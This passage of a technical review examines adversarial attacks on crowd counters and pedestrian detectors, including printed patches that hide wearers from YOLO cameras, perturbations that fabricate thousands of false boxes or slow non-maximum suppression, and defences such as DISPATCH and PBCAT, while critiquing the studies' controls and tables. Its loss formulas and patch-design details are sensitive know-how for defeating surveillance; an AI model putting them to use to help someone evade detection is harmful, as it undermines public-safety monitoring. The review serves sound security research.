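| New attack, built on P2PNet | 272 | 48% | 19.2 | 0.82 |

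The new attack does more than three times as much damage as the six attacks that optimise each picture, and its quality scores are only slightly worse. Anisha and colleagues describe its quality as 67% better than DiffAttack's because 19.25 decibels is 67% more than 11.52. Decibels are logarithmic, so this percentage means little. The new attack's average squared change is about a sixth of DiffAttack's.

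The error of 260 also conflicts with the transfer matrix, which lists 339 for the same surrogate and target. The study does not explain the difference.

A typical change of 28 grey levels is more than a tenth of the brightness range, so the description "imperceptible" is doubtful. The new attack's SSIM of 0.82 is also the second lowest in the table, after DiffAttack's. An operator watching the video might notice the change, but one who receives only the counts would not.

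### What blur, haze and noise do

Ordinary image damage also makes networks miss people. Hasan and Peng's benchmark, CrowdCC, applies 23 kinds of damage at three strengths to the test pictures. When the damage crops or covers people, the benchmark removes them from the true count so that networks aren't penalized for missing them. The table gives the increase in MAE, averaged across 26 networks and the three strengths.

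| Damage | ShanghaiTech A | ShanghaiTech B | UCF-QNRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant parts out of focus | 22% | 320% | 29% |
| Camera motion blur | 17% | 170% | 19% |
| Haze | 39% | 252% | 28% |
| Gaussian noise | 49% | 183% | 35% |

The large percentages on ShanghaiTech B partly reflect its low clean error. Across the benchmark's four datasets, loss of focus in the distance is the most harmful, increasing error by 99% on average, and shadows are the least harmful, at 12%. The blur can be mild, ranging on ShanghaiTech A from about one pixel to under three at the typical spacing between heads.

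Damage causes errors in the same direction as the attack. Hasan and Peng found that, in the four networks that output locations, damage lowered recall by 0.052 on average but precision by only 0.013, so the added errors were mostly missed people, with few false detections. A fall in the count therefore doesn't show that a perturbation is adversarial.

The networks that suffer most from ordinary damage also tend to suffer most from the attack:

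| Network | Average increase over 23 kinds of damage | MAE under SASNet's perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| P2PNet | 40% | 420 |
| PET | 35% | 365 |
| APGCC | 30% | 398 |
| Gramformer | 24% | 258 |
| FIDTM | 20% | 339 |

Both columns are for ShanghaiTech A, and the three point-regression models lead both. Five networks are too few to prove a connection, but one would expect this pattern if the attack worked partly by degrading the picture.

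### Why the attack needs a control

Anisha and colleagues compared their attack with clean images and with other attacks, but not with any control perturbation of the same strength, such as random noise, a uniform tint or blur.

The benchmark's noise can serve as a control only if the attack stayed within its limit of 8 grey levels. The noise has three strengths, with standard deviations of about 3, 6 and 13 grey levels, and their average of 7 is close to that limit. It raised the error on ShanghaiTech A by about half, whereas the white-box attacks multiplied the error by seven. If the attack's perturbations stayed within the limit, most of their effect must come from their pattern. But if the typical change was 28 levels, even the strongest noise is less than half as large, and the comparison can't show whether the perturbations' pattern or their size accounts for the difference.

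The rival attacks are a better rough control because they changed the pictures by a similar amount. In pictures of more than 1,000 people, the six attacks that optimise each picture had a PSNR of about 17.4 dB, a typical change of 34 grey levels, and FIDTM's error was between 241 and 273. The new attack changed these pictures by about 29 levels but raised the error above 1,000. The amount of change alone therefore can't explain the damage, so the new attack's pattern must matter.

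This still doesn't show that the pattern exploits something the networks have learned. Even without optimisation, a smooth perturbation that reduces the contrast between heads and background might hide far more people than fine noise of the same strength. The penalties on roughness and frequency favour smooth perturbations, so random noise alone would be an unfair control. A better control would match the perturbation in both size and smoothness.

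Another useful test would be to swap the perturbations between photographs, so that their size and texture stayed the same but they no longer fit the heads in the picture. If the count recovered, that would show the attack depends on the fit. If it didn't, the generator would be producing a pattern that works on any picture, and the attacker wouldn't need a new one for each photograph.

The transfer ratio can't separate these possibilities because it counts general damage as transfer. For example, HMoDE's perturbation raises P2PNet's error from 46 to 421, an increase of 375. If a matched control raised the error to 396, optimisation would account for only 25 of that increase. If the control raised it to 71, optimisation would account for 350. The published ratio would be 1.69 in both cases.

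Other researchers could run such controls for two of the seven surrogates, SASNet and P2PNet, because simurgh7 published the attack code for both in *CrowdGen*.

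## A patch that hides its wearer from pedestrian detectors

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a person can hide from a detector by holding a printed patch, without needing access to the video data. Earlier printed attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in clothing, size and pose.

### The cardboard patch of 2019

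The target was YOLOv2, which finds all objects in a single pass. It divides the picture into cells of 32×32 pixels and predicts five boxes for each cell, so a 416×416 picture has 13×13×5 = 845 boxes. Each box has a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class, such as "person".

The attacker freezes the network's weights and changes the patch's pixels to minimise

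L = L_obj + αL_nps + βL_tv, where L_obj = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the objectness of candidate box i. The other two terms favour printable colours and smooth transitions. Only the highest objectness counts, so each step weakens whichever box is currently strongest. During the search, the patch sits at the centre of each person in many photographs, with random changes in angle, size and brightness.

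A patch on the torso can remove the whole box because YOLOv2 doesn't find the head, arms and legs separately. A cell near the person's centre predicts the entire box, which is discarded if its score falls below the threshold. That score depends on a wide area around the cell, so a strong pattern on the torso can outweigh the visible head and legs. Neighbouring cells may also predict boxes for the same person, and the patch has to lower their scores too. Thys and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the patch was off-centre, which they attribute to the search placing it only at the centre.

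They tested patches trained with three different objectives, and a patch of random noise, on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs. The last column gives the share of people the detector still found at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | AP | People still found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise | 94% | 87% |
| Lowers the class score | 82% | 78% |
| Lowers objectness × class score | 43% | 39% |
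| Lowers objectness | 26% | 26% |

The noise patch hid 13% of people and the best patch hid 74%, so the optimised pattern accounts for about 61 percentage points of the best patch's effect. Lowering only the class score worked badly, perhaps because the detector then tends to label the person as another class instead of removing the box. One patch that lowered the product of both scores resembled a teddy bear, a class YOLOv2 can detect.

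The evidence for the printed version, about 40 cm square, is much weaker. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding it and report that it works "quite well", but give no success rate. They also found that their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies each one.

### TriPatch's three losses

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that attacking a single score leaves the rest of the detector free to compensate. Their method, TriPatch, minimises a weighted sum of three losses and a term that keeps the patch's colours printable:

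- L_det = average of cₙ
- L_iou = average of IoU(Bₙ, B*ₘ) × cₙ
- L_nms = average of log(1 + e^(IoU(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) − t)) × cᵢcⱼ

Bₙ is a predicted person box, cₙ is its confidence, B*ₘ is the true box of person m, and t is the overlap limit in non-maximum suppression, typically 0.5. The first two losses use only boxes above a confidence threshold, and the third uses pairs of the most confident boxes.

L_det uses an average where Thys and colleagues used a maximum. An average can be low even when the detector still finds the person. For example, one box scoring 0.90 and nine scoring 0.30 average 0.36, but the first box would still appear on the operator's screen.

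This invented example shows how a detector can miss a pedestrian. Three boxes cover the same person, and the confidence threshold and overlap limit are both 0.5.

| Box | Confidence, no patch | Overlap with person, no patch | Confidence, patch | Overlap with person, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

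Without the patch, non-maximum suppression keeps box A and removes boxes B and C as duplicates. With the patch, C falls below the confidence threshold, while B shifts away from the person but scores higher than A. If A and B overlap by 0.54, non-maximum suppression keeps B and deletes the better-placed A. B overlaps the person by only 0.43, so the test counts the pedestrian as missed and B as a false detection. An operator would still see a box over part of the person. To remove that box too, the patch has to push all three confidences below 0.5.

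The third loss doesn't clearly encourage this kind of deletion. Yan and colleagues write that it either spreads the boxes out or makes them overlap enough to suppress each other, but minimising the formula favours only smaller overlaps. If A and B overlapped by less than 0.5, both would survive and A would still mark the person. The boxes also can't all suppress each other, because non-maximum suppression always keeps the highest-scoring one.

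The loss probably works mainly by lowering confidence. With t = 0.5, going from complete overlap to none reduces the logarithm only from 0.97 to 0.47, while lowering the confidences can bring the whole term close to zero. Yan and colleagues report that removing any of the three losses weakened the attack on YOLOv5. But all three losses fall as confidence falls, so this result doesn't show that each one disrupts a different stage of the detector.

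### Which way to read the transfer table

Yan and colleagues tested TriPatch on INRIA and on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They tested every patch on eight detectors, Faster R-CNN and seven versions of YOLO. The table gives the mAP on INRIA in per cent.

| | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 37.2 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 44.3 |
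| YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 21.6 | 10.9 | 18.4 | 22.2 | 37.6 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.3 | 9.4 | 2.2 | 29.3 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 32.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 34.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.3 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 6.2 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 32.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 25.7 | 34.9 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.3 | 13.3 | 8.2 | 31.6 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 32.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.2 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 36.9 | 10.2 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 28.4 |

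The study is inconsistent about the axes. The columns are labeled as the surrogates, but the discussion treats them as the targets. If the labels are right, a patch built on YOLOv2 defeats every detector, and an attacker wouldn't need to know which one a camera uses. If the discussion is right, YOLOv2 is easy to fool, with an mAP of at most 1.2%, and Faster R-CNN is harder, at 28% to 44%.

The numbers favour the discussion, because the columns behave like targets. For any target, the patch built on that same detector should normally do the most damage and so give the lowest value. This happens in five of the eight columns but only one of the eight rows. The same test on MS-COCO doesn't distinguish columns from rows, because it holds for six of each.

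The labels also imply that a YOLOv2 patch cuts Faster R-CNN to 1.2%, while the patch built on Faster R-CNN cuts it only to 28.4%. Other studies make this hard to believe. In *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the best YOLOv2 patch tested left Faster R-CNN at 16%. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025), YOLOv2 patches left it at about 70%.

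Some evidence conflicts with this. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, not every patch worked well against YOLOv2, as those built on YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny left it at 31% and 39%. The discussion in the TriPatch study also wrongly describes the attacks in the same results as generally stronger on INRIA, when the average mAP is lower on MS-COCO (9.7%) than on INRIA (15.7%). The columns are probably the targets, but the YOLOv2 figures are surprisingly low on either reading.

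If so, the choice of surrogate hardly matters on INRIA. The average mAP over the eight targets is between 14% and 17% for every surrogate, but the average for each target ranges from 0.5% to 35%. Anisha and colleagues found a similar pattern for crowd counters.

### Clean detections as the ground truth

Yan, Thys, Huang, Bagley and their colleagues all treat each detector's output on clean pictures as the correct answer, so the clean mAP is 100% by definition. This isolates the effect of the patch, but it leaves out people the detector had already missed and counts its false boxes as real people. It also means each detector is tested against slightly different labels.

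The TriPatch study has no control patch, and the effect of a control varies a lot between set-ups. Random noise left YOLOv2 at 94% in the 2019 study but at 71% in tests by Huang and colleagues, where a plain grey square left Faster R-CNN at 62%. TriPatch's figures are so far below these that its pattern almost certainly matters, but how much is unknown. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares three researchers with the TriPatch study, does include controls. On MS-COCO, a grey patch left Faster R-CNN at 47% and the optimised patch left it at 29%.

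Yan and colleagues also claim that TriPatch outperforms five earlier attacks. This comparison uses TriPatch's white-box figures, which don't measure transfer. It also looks different beside the results Huang and colleagues published for their own attack, T-SEA, and for the 2019 method. The table gives the white-box mAP on INRIA in per cent.

| Detector | TriPatch | T-SEA, according to Yan | T-SEA, according to Huang | 2019 method, according to Yan | 2019 method, according to Huang |
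|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 2.2 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 18.9 | 23.1 | 4.2 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| YOLOv5 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.4 | 31.2 | 3.1 | 39.4 | 8.6 |

By Huang's figures, T-SEA beats TriPatch on five of the six detectors, and even the 2019 method beats TriPatch on two. Differences in set-up could explain this. But five of the figures from Yan and colleagues match Huang's to two decimal places, so Yan and colleagues may have copied some results and rerun others under different conditions, and the columns would then mix results from two experiments.

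### Half a metre to a metre and a half

In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each of the nine combinations and found the patch most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", but that is very close for a surveillance camera.

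A camera three metres above the floor can't be closer than 1.7 metres to a patch worn on the chest at a height of 1.3 metres. For the viewing angle to be within 30 degrees of straight on, the camera has to be at least 1.7 / sin 30° = 3.4 metres from the patch. The trials therefore fit a camera mounted at about head height at a door or ticket gate better than one on a ceiling or pole. At six metres, the patch would fill one sixteenth as many pixels as at 1.5 metres.

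In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 kinds of patch with a phone at three, six and nine metres. Average precision (AP) rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased, so the patches hid fewer people from farther away.

A patch's effect also depends on the type of footage. When Huang and colleagues pasted a patch built using YOLOv5 into 559 frames from security cameras, YOLOv5's mAP was 39%, compared with 1.4% on INRIA.

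### Patches made of larger blocks

Distance weakens a patch partly because several of its pixels merge into one camera pixel. A fine black-and-white checkerboard turns grey, for example, while larger blocks of colour survive. Bagley and colleagues therefore build patches from clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Every pixel in a cluster takes the cluster's average colour, so changing one of its n pixels shifts the whole cluster's colour by 1/n of that change. This lets the attacker calculate gradients through the clustering step and adjust the clusters during the search. Clustering a patch only after it was finished didn't help. It left YOLOv2's AP at 31%, compared with 25% for the 2019 method.

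Their physical test is easier to repeat than the earlier ones. They put a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen can show each patch in exactly the same position, so differences in pose, clothing or printing can't affect the comparison. The controls were a black screen and random noise.

They measured YOLOv2's highest detection score at two to nine metres and from various angles. The clustered patches beat the 2019 method at most distances, but the results were erratic. All the patches tended to become less effective with distance, but the detector's scores also fell for cut-outs with no patch or with noise, so a low score at nine metres doesn't by itself show that a patch works. The test also can't show what happens when a person walks or a shirt creases. When real people carried the patches, both the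 clustered patch and the 2019 method failed in most positions where the wearer had turned or moved off-centre.

Bagley and colleagues also pasted patches built on YOLOv2 into INRIA pictures and tested them on other detectors. The table gives the AP in per cent. YOLOv5n and YOLOv5x are the smallest and largest versions of YOLOv5, and DETR uses a transformer, a different type of network. The clustered column gives the result for the stronger of two patches on each detector.

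| Target | Random noise | 2019 method | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 92 | 25 | 16 |
| YOLOv5n | 92 | 35 | 27 |
| YOLOv5s | 94 | 33 | 38 |
| YOLOv5m | 97 | 74 | 62 |
| YOLOv5l | 86 | 75 | 68 |
| YOLOv5x | 88 | 81 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 73 | 69 |
| DETR | 78 | 51 | 49 |

The best patch lowered YOLOv5x's AP only about ten points more than noise did. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use might therefore hide well from a small one but hardly at all from a larger one of the same family. Bagley and colleagues also tried the black-box attack physically, but write that the results were "not good enough to be reported".

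### Defences and an attacker who knows about them

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues covers 11 defences. The best raised the average AP on attacked pictures from 31% to about 76%. But attackers who knew the defence could often get around it, and one of the more resistant methods took about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for live video.

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) repairs the picture before it reaches the detector. A diffusion model redraws the whole picture in two passes, each filling in half the squares of a checkerboard from the other half. The system then compares the redrawn picture with the original and replaces the regions that changed most, since a patch is unlikely to be redrawn in its original form. Against a patch made by the 2019 method, this raised YOLOv3's mAP from 50% to 90%, about the same as on clean pictures. Redrawing takes about a third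 of a second per picture.

In the physical test, a printed patch hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the lighting, and the defence cut this to between 17% and 26%. The test counted people as hidden if YOLOv3 detected them with a confidence of 0.9 or lower, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might still have found many of them.

To simulate an attacker who knows about DISPATCH, Ma and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the patch and its redrawn version. The defended detector stayed at about 90%, but the penalty made the patches much weaker. Without the defence, patches made with the mildest penalty they tested left YOLOv3 at 76%, compared with 50% for patches made without it. They conclude that fooling the detector conflicts with keeping the patch close to its redrawn version. A stronger test would optimise the patch directly against the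 detector's output after redrawing.

The evidence for adversarial training is better in this respect. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on pictures in which about half of the objects carry a patch and faint noise covers the whole image. Their training method keeps only the parts of each patch with the largest gradients, where a change harms the detector most. They then used the 2019 method to build new patches with full access to the retrained detector. The table gives the AP on INRIA under attack, in per cent.

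| Detector | Normal training | Training on faint noise | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37 | 56 | 78 |
| FCOS | 54 | 30 | 58 |
| DN-DETR | 2 | 24 | 56 |

Faster R-CNN's AP on clean pictures fell only from 96% to 95%. Ten existing defences that don't retrain the detector on attacks in this way left its AP at 64% or less when the attacker knew about them, and some made it worse than no defence. The noise in PBCAT's training seems to be essential, because training on patches alone gave an AP of 35% under attack, slightly below the 37% from normal training.

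Li and colleagues conclude that PBCAT works across different detectors, but it improved FCOS by only four points over normal training. They emphasise PBCAT's 28-point lead over training on faint noise, but that lead is large mainly because training on faint noise made FCOS much easier to attack. Their filmed tests used patterned clothing instead of a printed square, so the figures in the table come only from patches pasted into image files.

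## Detecting pedestrians who are not there

An attacker can also run the optimisation in the other direction and make a detector draw boxes where nobody is standing. Each false person needs a score above the threshold, and the box must then survive non-maximum suppression, so tiny errors don't add up as they do on a density map.

### From 10,647 candidates to false boxes

YOLOv3 divides a picture of 416×416 pixels into three grids and predicts three boxes for every cell:

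3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647

In an ordinary picture, nearly all of these boxes score below the threshold. If the attacker only raised the scores, many of the new boxes would cover the same spots and suppress each other, so the attacker also has to reduce the overlaps.

The boxes don't have to separate completely. Two boxes of equal size and width w, side by side with their centres d pixels apart, have an intersection over union of

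(w − d) / (w + d)

This is below 0.5 whenever w is less than 3d. The cells of the finest grid are 8 pixels wide, so neighbouring boxes there both survive if they are narrower than 24 pixels.

Hundreds of pedestrian boxes fit into the picture even at a realistic size. Boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 high can be placed every 14 pixels horizontally and every 34 vertically without suppressing each other, which gives 27 columns and 10 rows, or 270 boxes. Shrinking the boxes is mainly useful to an attacker who wants thousands of them.

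Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, went for thousands. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a study of defences, describes their method as the pioneering attack on non-maximum suppression. They minimise the average over all boxes of

(s − 1)² + (wh / WH)²

where s is the box's confidence, w and h are its width and height, and W and H are those of the picture. The first part pushes every confidence towards 1 and the second shrinks the boxes. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the overlap of each pair directly, but 10,647 boxes form about 57 million pairs. That version took 40 minutes per picture instead of 22 and succeeded less often.

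The size term is weak for small boxes. A 40×100-pixel box contributes only 0.0005 through its size, while a confidence of 0.05 contributes 0.90. The optimisation therefore mostly raises scores and shrinks mainly the large boxes.

On 100 everyday photographs, the attack increased the number of boxes YOLOv3 drew from 812 to 286,469, or from about 8 to 2,865 per picture. These were boxes of any kind, since the main tests attacked all 80 object classes. Wang and colleagues also demonstrate a version for the class "person" only, which works on boxes that already score highest for that class, but they do not count the false people it produces.

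The size of the perturbation depends on how far the attacker wants the loss to fall. The largest published values are too high to be ordinary measures of overall size on a colour scale of 0 to 1, so they are probably sums of squared changes. In that case, the typical change was about 3 grey levels at a setting of 0.3, 15 at 0.7 and 42 at 0.9, the highest setting. Only the weaker attacks are comparable to the usual limit of 8 grey levels.

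As a defence, Wang and colleagues discarded all boxes below a certain size, apparently about 4,200 square pixels. They judged this ineffective because the false positive rate, the share of boxes that are wrong, hardly changed. But this rate can stay high even when a filter removes most of the false boxes. Removing nine tenths of them here would have left about 286 beside 8 real ones, a rate of 97%. The filter would also delete a real pedestrian whose box measured 40×100 pixels.

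### When mAP can't tell adding from hiding

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, attacked four detectors with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten steps per picture. Their fabrication attack increases the detector's training loss, with the detector's own clean output as the correct answer. In a later study, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, use only the objectness part and treat the picture as empty. For candidates with objectness Cᵢ, the attacker then increases

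Σ −log(1 − Cᵢ)

The slope of each term with respect to the candidate's raw score is Cᵢ. A candidate with Cᵢ = 0.90 therefore gets 18 times the weight of one with Cᵢ = 0.05, so the attack starts with places that already look a little like objects.

The table gives the mAP in per cent from the first study, on a dataset with 20 object classes. YOLOv3 appears with two backbones, and SSD is another detector that detects all objects in one pass.

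| Detector | Clean | Fabrication attack | Hiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 83.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 72.5 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| SSD, 300×300 | 78.1 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| SSD, 512×512 | 79.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 |

Both attacks ruin the detectors, but the mAP is much the same whether the detector reports nothing or covers the picture with false boxes, and it doesn't measure how many false boxes there were. The later study defines a success rate for fabrication as the share of pictures in which the detector draws more boxes than before. One extra box counts as a success, so this rate doesn't measure the number of false boxes either.

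The false objects in TOG can belong to any class, and the attacker optimises a new perturbation for every picture. Chow and colleagues also tested a single perturbation for all pictures, but that one hides objects.

### One perturbation for every frame

For live video, an attacker would want a single perturbation that creates false detections on any frame. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, trained one on 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others. They aimed to slow the detector by giving it more boxes to compare.

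The attack's loss has three parts. The first raises the scores of candidates below the threshold of 0.25, the second shrinks the boxes that pass it, and the third keeps the boxes of real objects in place. The attacker chooses the class of the false objects. The table gives results for YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, which produces 25,200 candidates for a 640×640-pixel picture. The last column compares the detector's output under attack with its output on clean pictures.

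| False objects | Candidates above threshold | Time for suppression step | Real objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Cars, weaker version | 9,000 | 13.0 ms | 77% |
| Cars, stronger version | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |
| People, stronger version | 19,500 | 37.9 ms | 10% |

At that picture size, the limits correspond to a typical change of about 7 grey levels for the weaker version and 16 for the stronger. Random noise with the same limits, used as a control, slightly shortened the suppression step instead of lengthening it. The optimised pattern therefore caused the extra candidates.

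These are candidate boxes before suppression, and Shapira and colleagues don't report how many remained afterwards. The stronger version of the attack also makes the detector miss most of the real objects.

In the worst case, no box suppresses another, and n candidates need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 190 million for 19,500 candidates. That is far below the factorial running time that Shapira and colleagues give. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, also describe the cost as roughly quadratic. In a test on 15 video clips, the whole detector took 62 milliseconds per frame instead of 25, which cut the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16.

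### Fewer objects on the wrong detector

Shapira and colleagues also ran the perturbation built on YOLOv5s against two other versions of YOLO, with cars as the false objects.

| Detector | Candidates, weaker | Real objects found, weaker | Candidates, stronger | Real objects found, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s (surrogate) | 9,000 | 77% | 19,200 | 18% |
| YOLOv3 | 60 | 69% | 10 | 10% |
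| YOLOv4 | 40 | 55% | 5 | 5% |

The study concludes that the perturbation doesn't transfer, which is true of the false objects. But the stronger version made YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 miss at least nine tenths of the real objects. An attacker trying to make a street look crowded could instead make it look empty, much as the printed patch in the shopping mall did with two of the five counters. Unoptimised noise of this strength might also hide many objects, and the study doesn't report a noise control for these two detectors.

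A single perturbation built on all three YOLO versions produced between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates on each. Shapira and colleagues infer that an attacker doesn't need to know which version is in use, but the results support this only for versions used to build the perturbation. A perturbation built on two of them left the third with 10 candidates. The published table lists those two as YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, but the appendix lists them as YOLOv5s and YOLOv4, which fits the numbers much better.

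Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for Daedalus. They used YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet to build adversarial examples that fool all three. The three models account for 55% of 1,696 detection projects they found on GitHub, so they expect one example to break more than half of the projects. That would require the projects to use the same weights as well as the same design. They tested no other detectors and write that transfer between different backbones is difficult.

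The evidence on whether TOG's fabrication attack transfers to other detectors comes from a single photograph of a person on a bicycle. The perturbation built on the smaller SSD made the larger SSD report many false objects, though fewer than the smaller one reported. It also affected YOLOv3 with the MobileNet backbone but failed on YOLOv3 with Darknet.

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues ran a broader test of Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and two related attacks against 15 YOLO models. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, the attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or even between sizes of the same version. Perturbations designed to work on any picture also failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving pictures to another. But in Shapira and colleagues' video test, a perturbation trained on one driving dataset slowed the detector on clips from another,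 so transfer between datasets may depend on which ones the attacker uses.

The survey mentions one attack with wider reach. *Steal Now and Attack Later* assembles false objects from components collected in advance, and it worked on several common detectors and a commercial vision service without knowledge of their models.

### A limit on the number of boxes

Many YOLO systems keep at most 300 boxes after suppression. The original tests used a limit of 30,000, which Monteuuis and colleagues consider unrealistic. With the limit at 300, the four attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes per picture. With a limit of 10, they left 6 to 8, compared with 5 on clean pictures.

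A limit of 10 boxes would be useless for watching crowds. It also doesn't stop false boxes with higher scores from displacing the boxes around real people. Because the limit applies after the suppression step, it doesn't make that step faster.

Some newer detectors have no suppression step. They learn during training to give each object one box, so a false box needs only a high enough score to be kept. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) built a separate perturbation, limited to 8/255, for each of three such detectors and applied each one unchanged to 593 driving frames it wasn't trained on.

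| Detector | Boxes per frame, clean | Boxes per frame, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 | 65.4 |

The increases are small compared with the thousands of boxes in Daedalus. They also vary between training runs. A second perturbation for RT-DETR with the same limit gave only 36.8 boxes. The attack doesn't target a particular class, so the extra boxes aren't necessarily people. In a control test on only six frames, random noise left YOLOv10's box count at about 7.5, while the optimised perturbation raised it to 10.5, which supports an adversarial effect. Gu and colleagues tested each perturbation only on the detector it was optimised for.

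### Posters and projectors

Wang and colleagues printed Daedalus patterns as posters and tested them indoors. The largest poster worked at up to 1.8 metres and within about 20 degrees of straight on. Their demonstrations used a laptop and a monitor, as in a stock-tracking system, so they provide little evidence about false pedestrians on a street camera.

Later physical tests used projectors and focused on self-driving cars. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, the DetStorm attack increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Monteuuis and colleagues couldn't include DetStorm in their comparison because its code isn't public.

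Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to deal specifically with false pedestrians or false heads, and researchers have studied hiding people much more than creating false detections. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reviews physical attacks on person detectors, starting with the 2019 cardboard patch and continuing with clothing meant to hide the wearer. Li and colleagues list the same attacks in their work on adversarial training. Yan and colleagues use a suppression loss that favours smaller overlaps, as Daedalus does, but they use it to hide people.

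### False people without an attacker

Crowd-counting networks also detect nonexistent people in ordinary images. In the 2021 paper *Understanding the impact of mistakes on background regions in crowd counting*, Modolo, Shuai and colleagues measured these errors in a slightly modified CSRNet. They drew a circle twice the size of each head and treated everything outside the circles as background. Background errors made up 18% to 49% of the total error, depending on the dataset.

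The usual MAE, computed over whole images, hides much of this. On ShanghaiTech B, the counter's error was 5.0 on the background and 10.7 around the heads, but only 9.1 on whole images, because people counted where there were none offset people missed elsewhere.

Modolo and colleagues then ran the counters on 1,468 pictures without people. The table gives the average number of people the counters reported, before and after the researchers added a branch that learns to mark the background and suppress the density there. WorldExpo is a set of surveillance frames.

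| Training data | People reported per empty picture | With background branch |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-QNRF | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| ShanghaiTech A | 27.6 | 19.7 |
| WorldExpo | 45.1 | 36.0 |

Foliage, stones and logos typically cause these errors. An unattacked counter can count more people in a picture with no people than the number of boxes *TrackFlood* added to an average YOLOv10 frame. The pictures and models differ, but the comparison shows that a false count is weak evidence of an attack. The background branch also suggests that better training data and a fairly simple change to the network can remove many of these errors.

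### What an operator would notice

None of these studies tested operators, but the results suggest what operators would see. Daedalus would be obvious to anyone watching the video with detection boxes drawn on it, because thousands of boxes would cover the picture. An operator who receives only a count might see it jump to exactly 300 and stay there, because of the limit on boxes.

If the perturbation is the same in every frame, the false boxes would probably stay in place on the screen while real people walked past. The weaker version of *Phantom Sponges* puts most of the false boxes towards the sides of the picture, away from where real objects usually appear, so in a street scene the detector can report pedestrians in the sky.

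The false boxes might also flicker. Shapira and colleagues stop raising a candidate's score once it reaches the threshold, so small changes between frames could push many false boxes back below it. A higher threshold might remove them, although Gu and colleagues note in *TrackFlood* that this didn't stop a related attack and also removed real detections. Systems that follow people from frame to frame would smooth out some of the flicker. In the tracking software tested in *TrackFlood*, a false person can stay in memory for 30 frames after the last detection.

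Delay is a less reliable sign. A system that takes 62 milliseconds per frame can still analyse ten frames per second, but not 30. In the *TrackFlood* tests with a limit of 8/255, the three detectors ran at their normal speed, and the most common type of tracker still finished every frame within 33 milliseconds.

When a crowd counter mistakes background for people, the error causes no delay and produces no boxes. On a fixed camera, it would probably appear as a steady overcount around the same tree or sign, which the operator could measure by running the counter on the empty scene.

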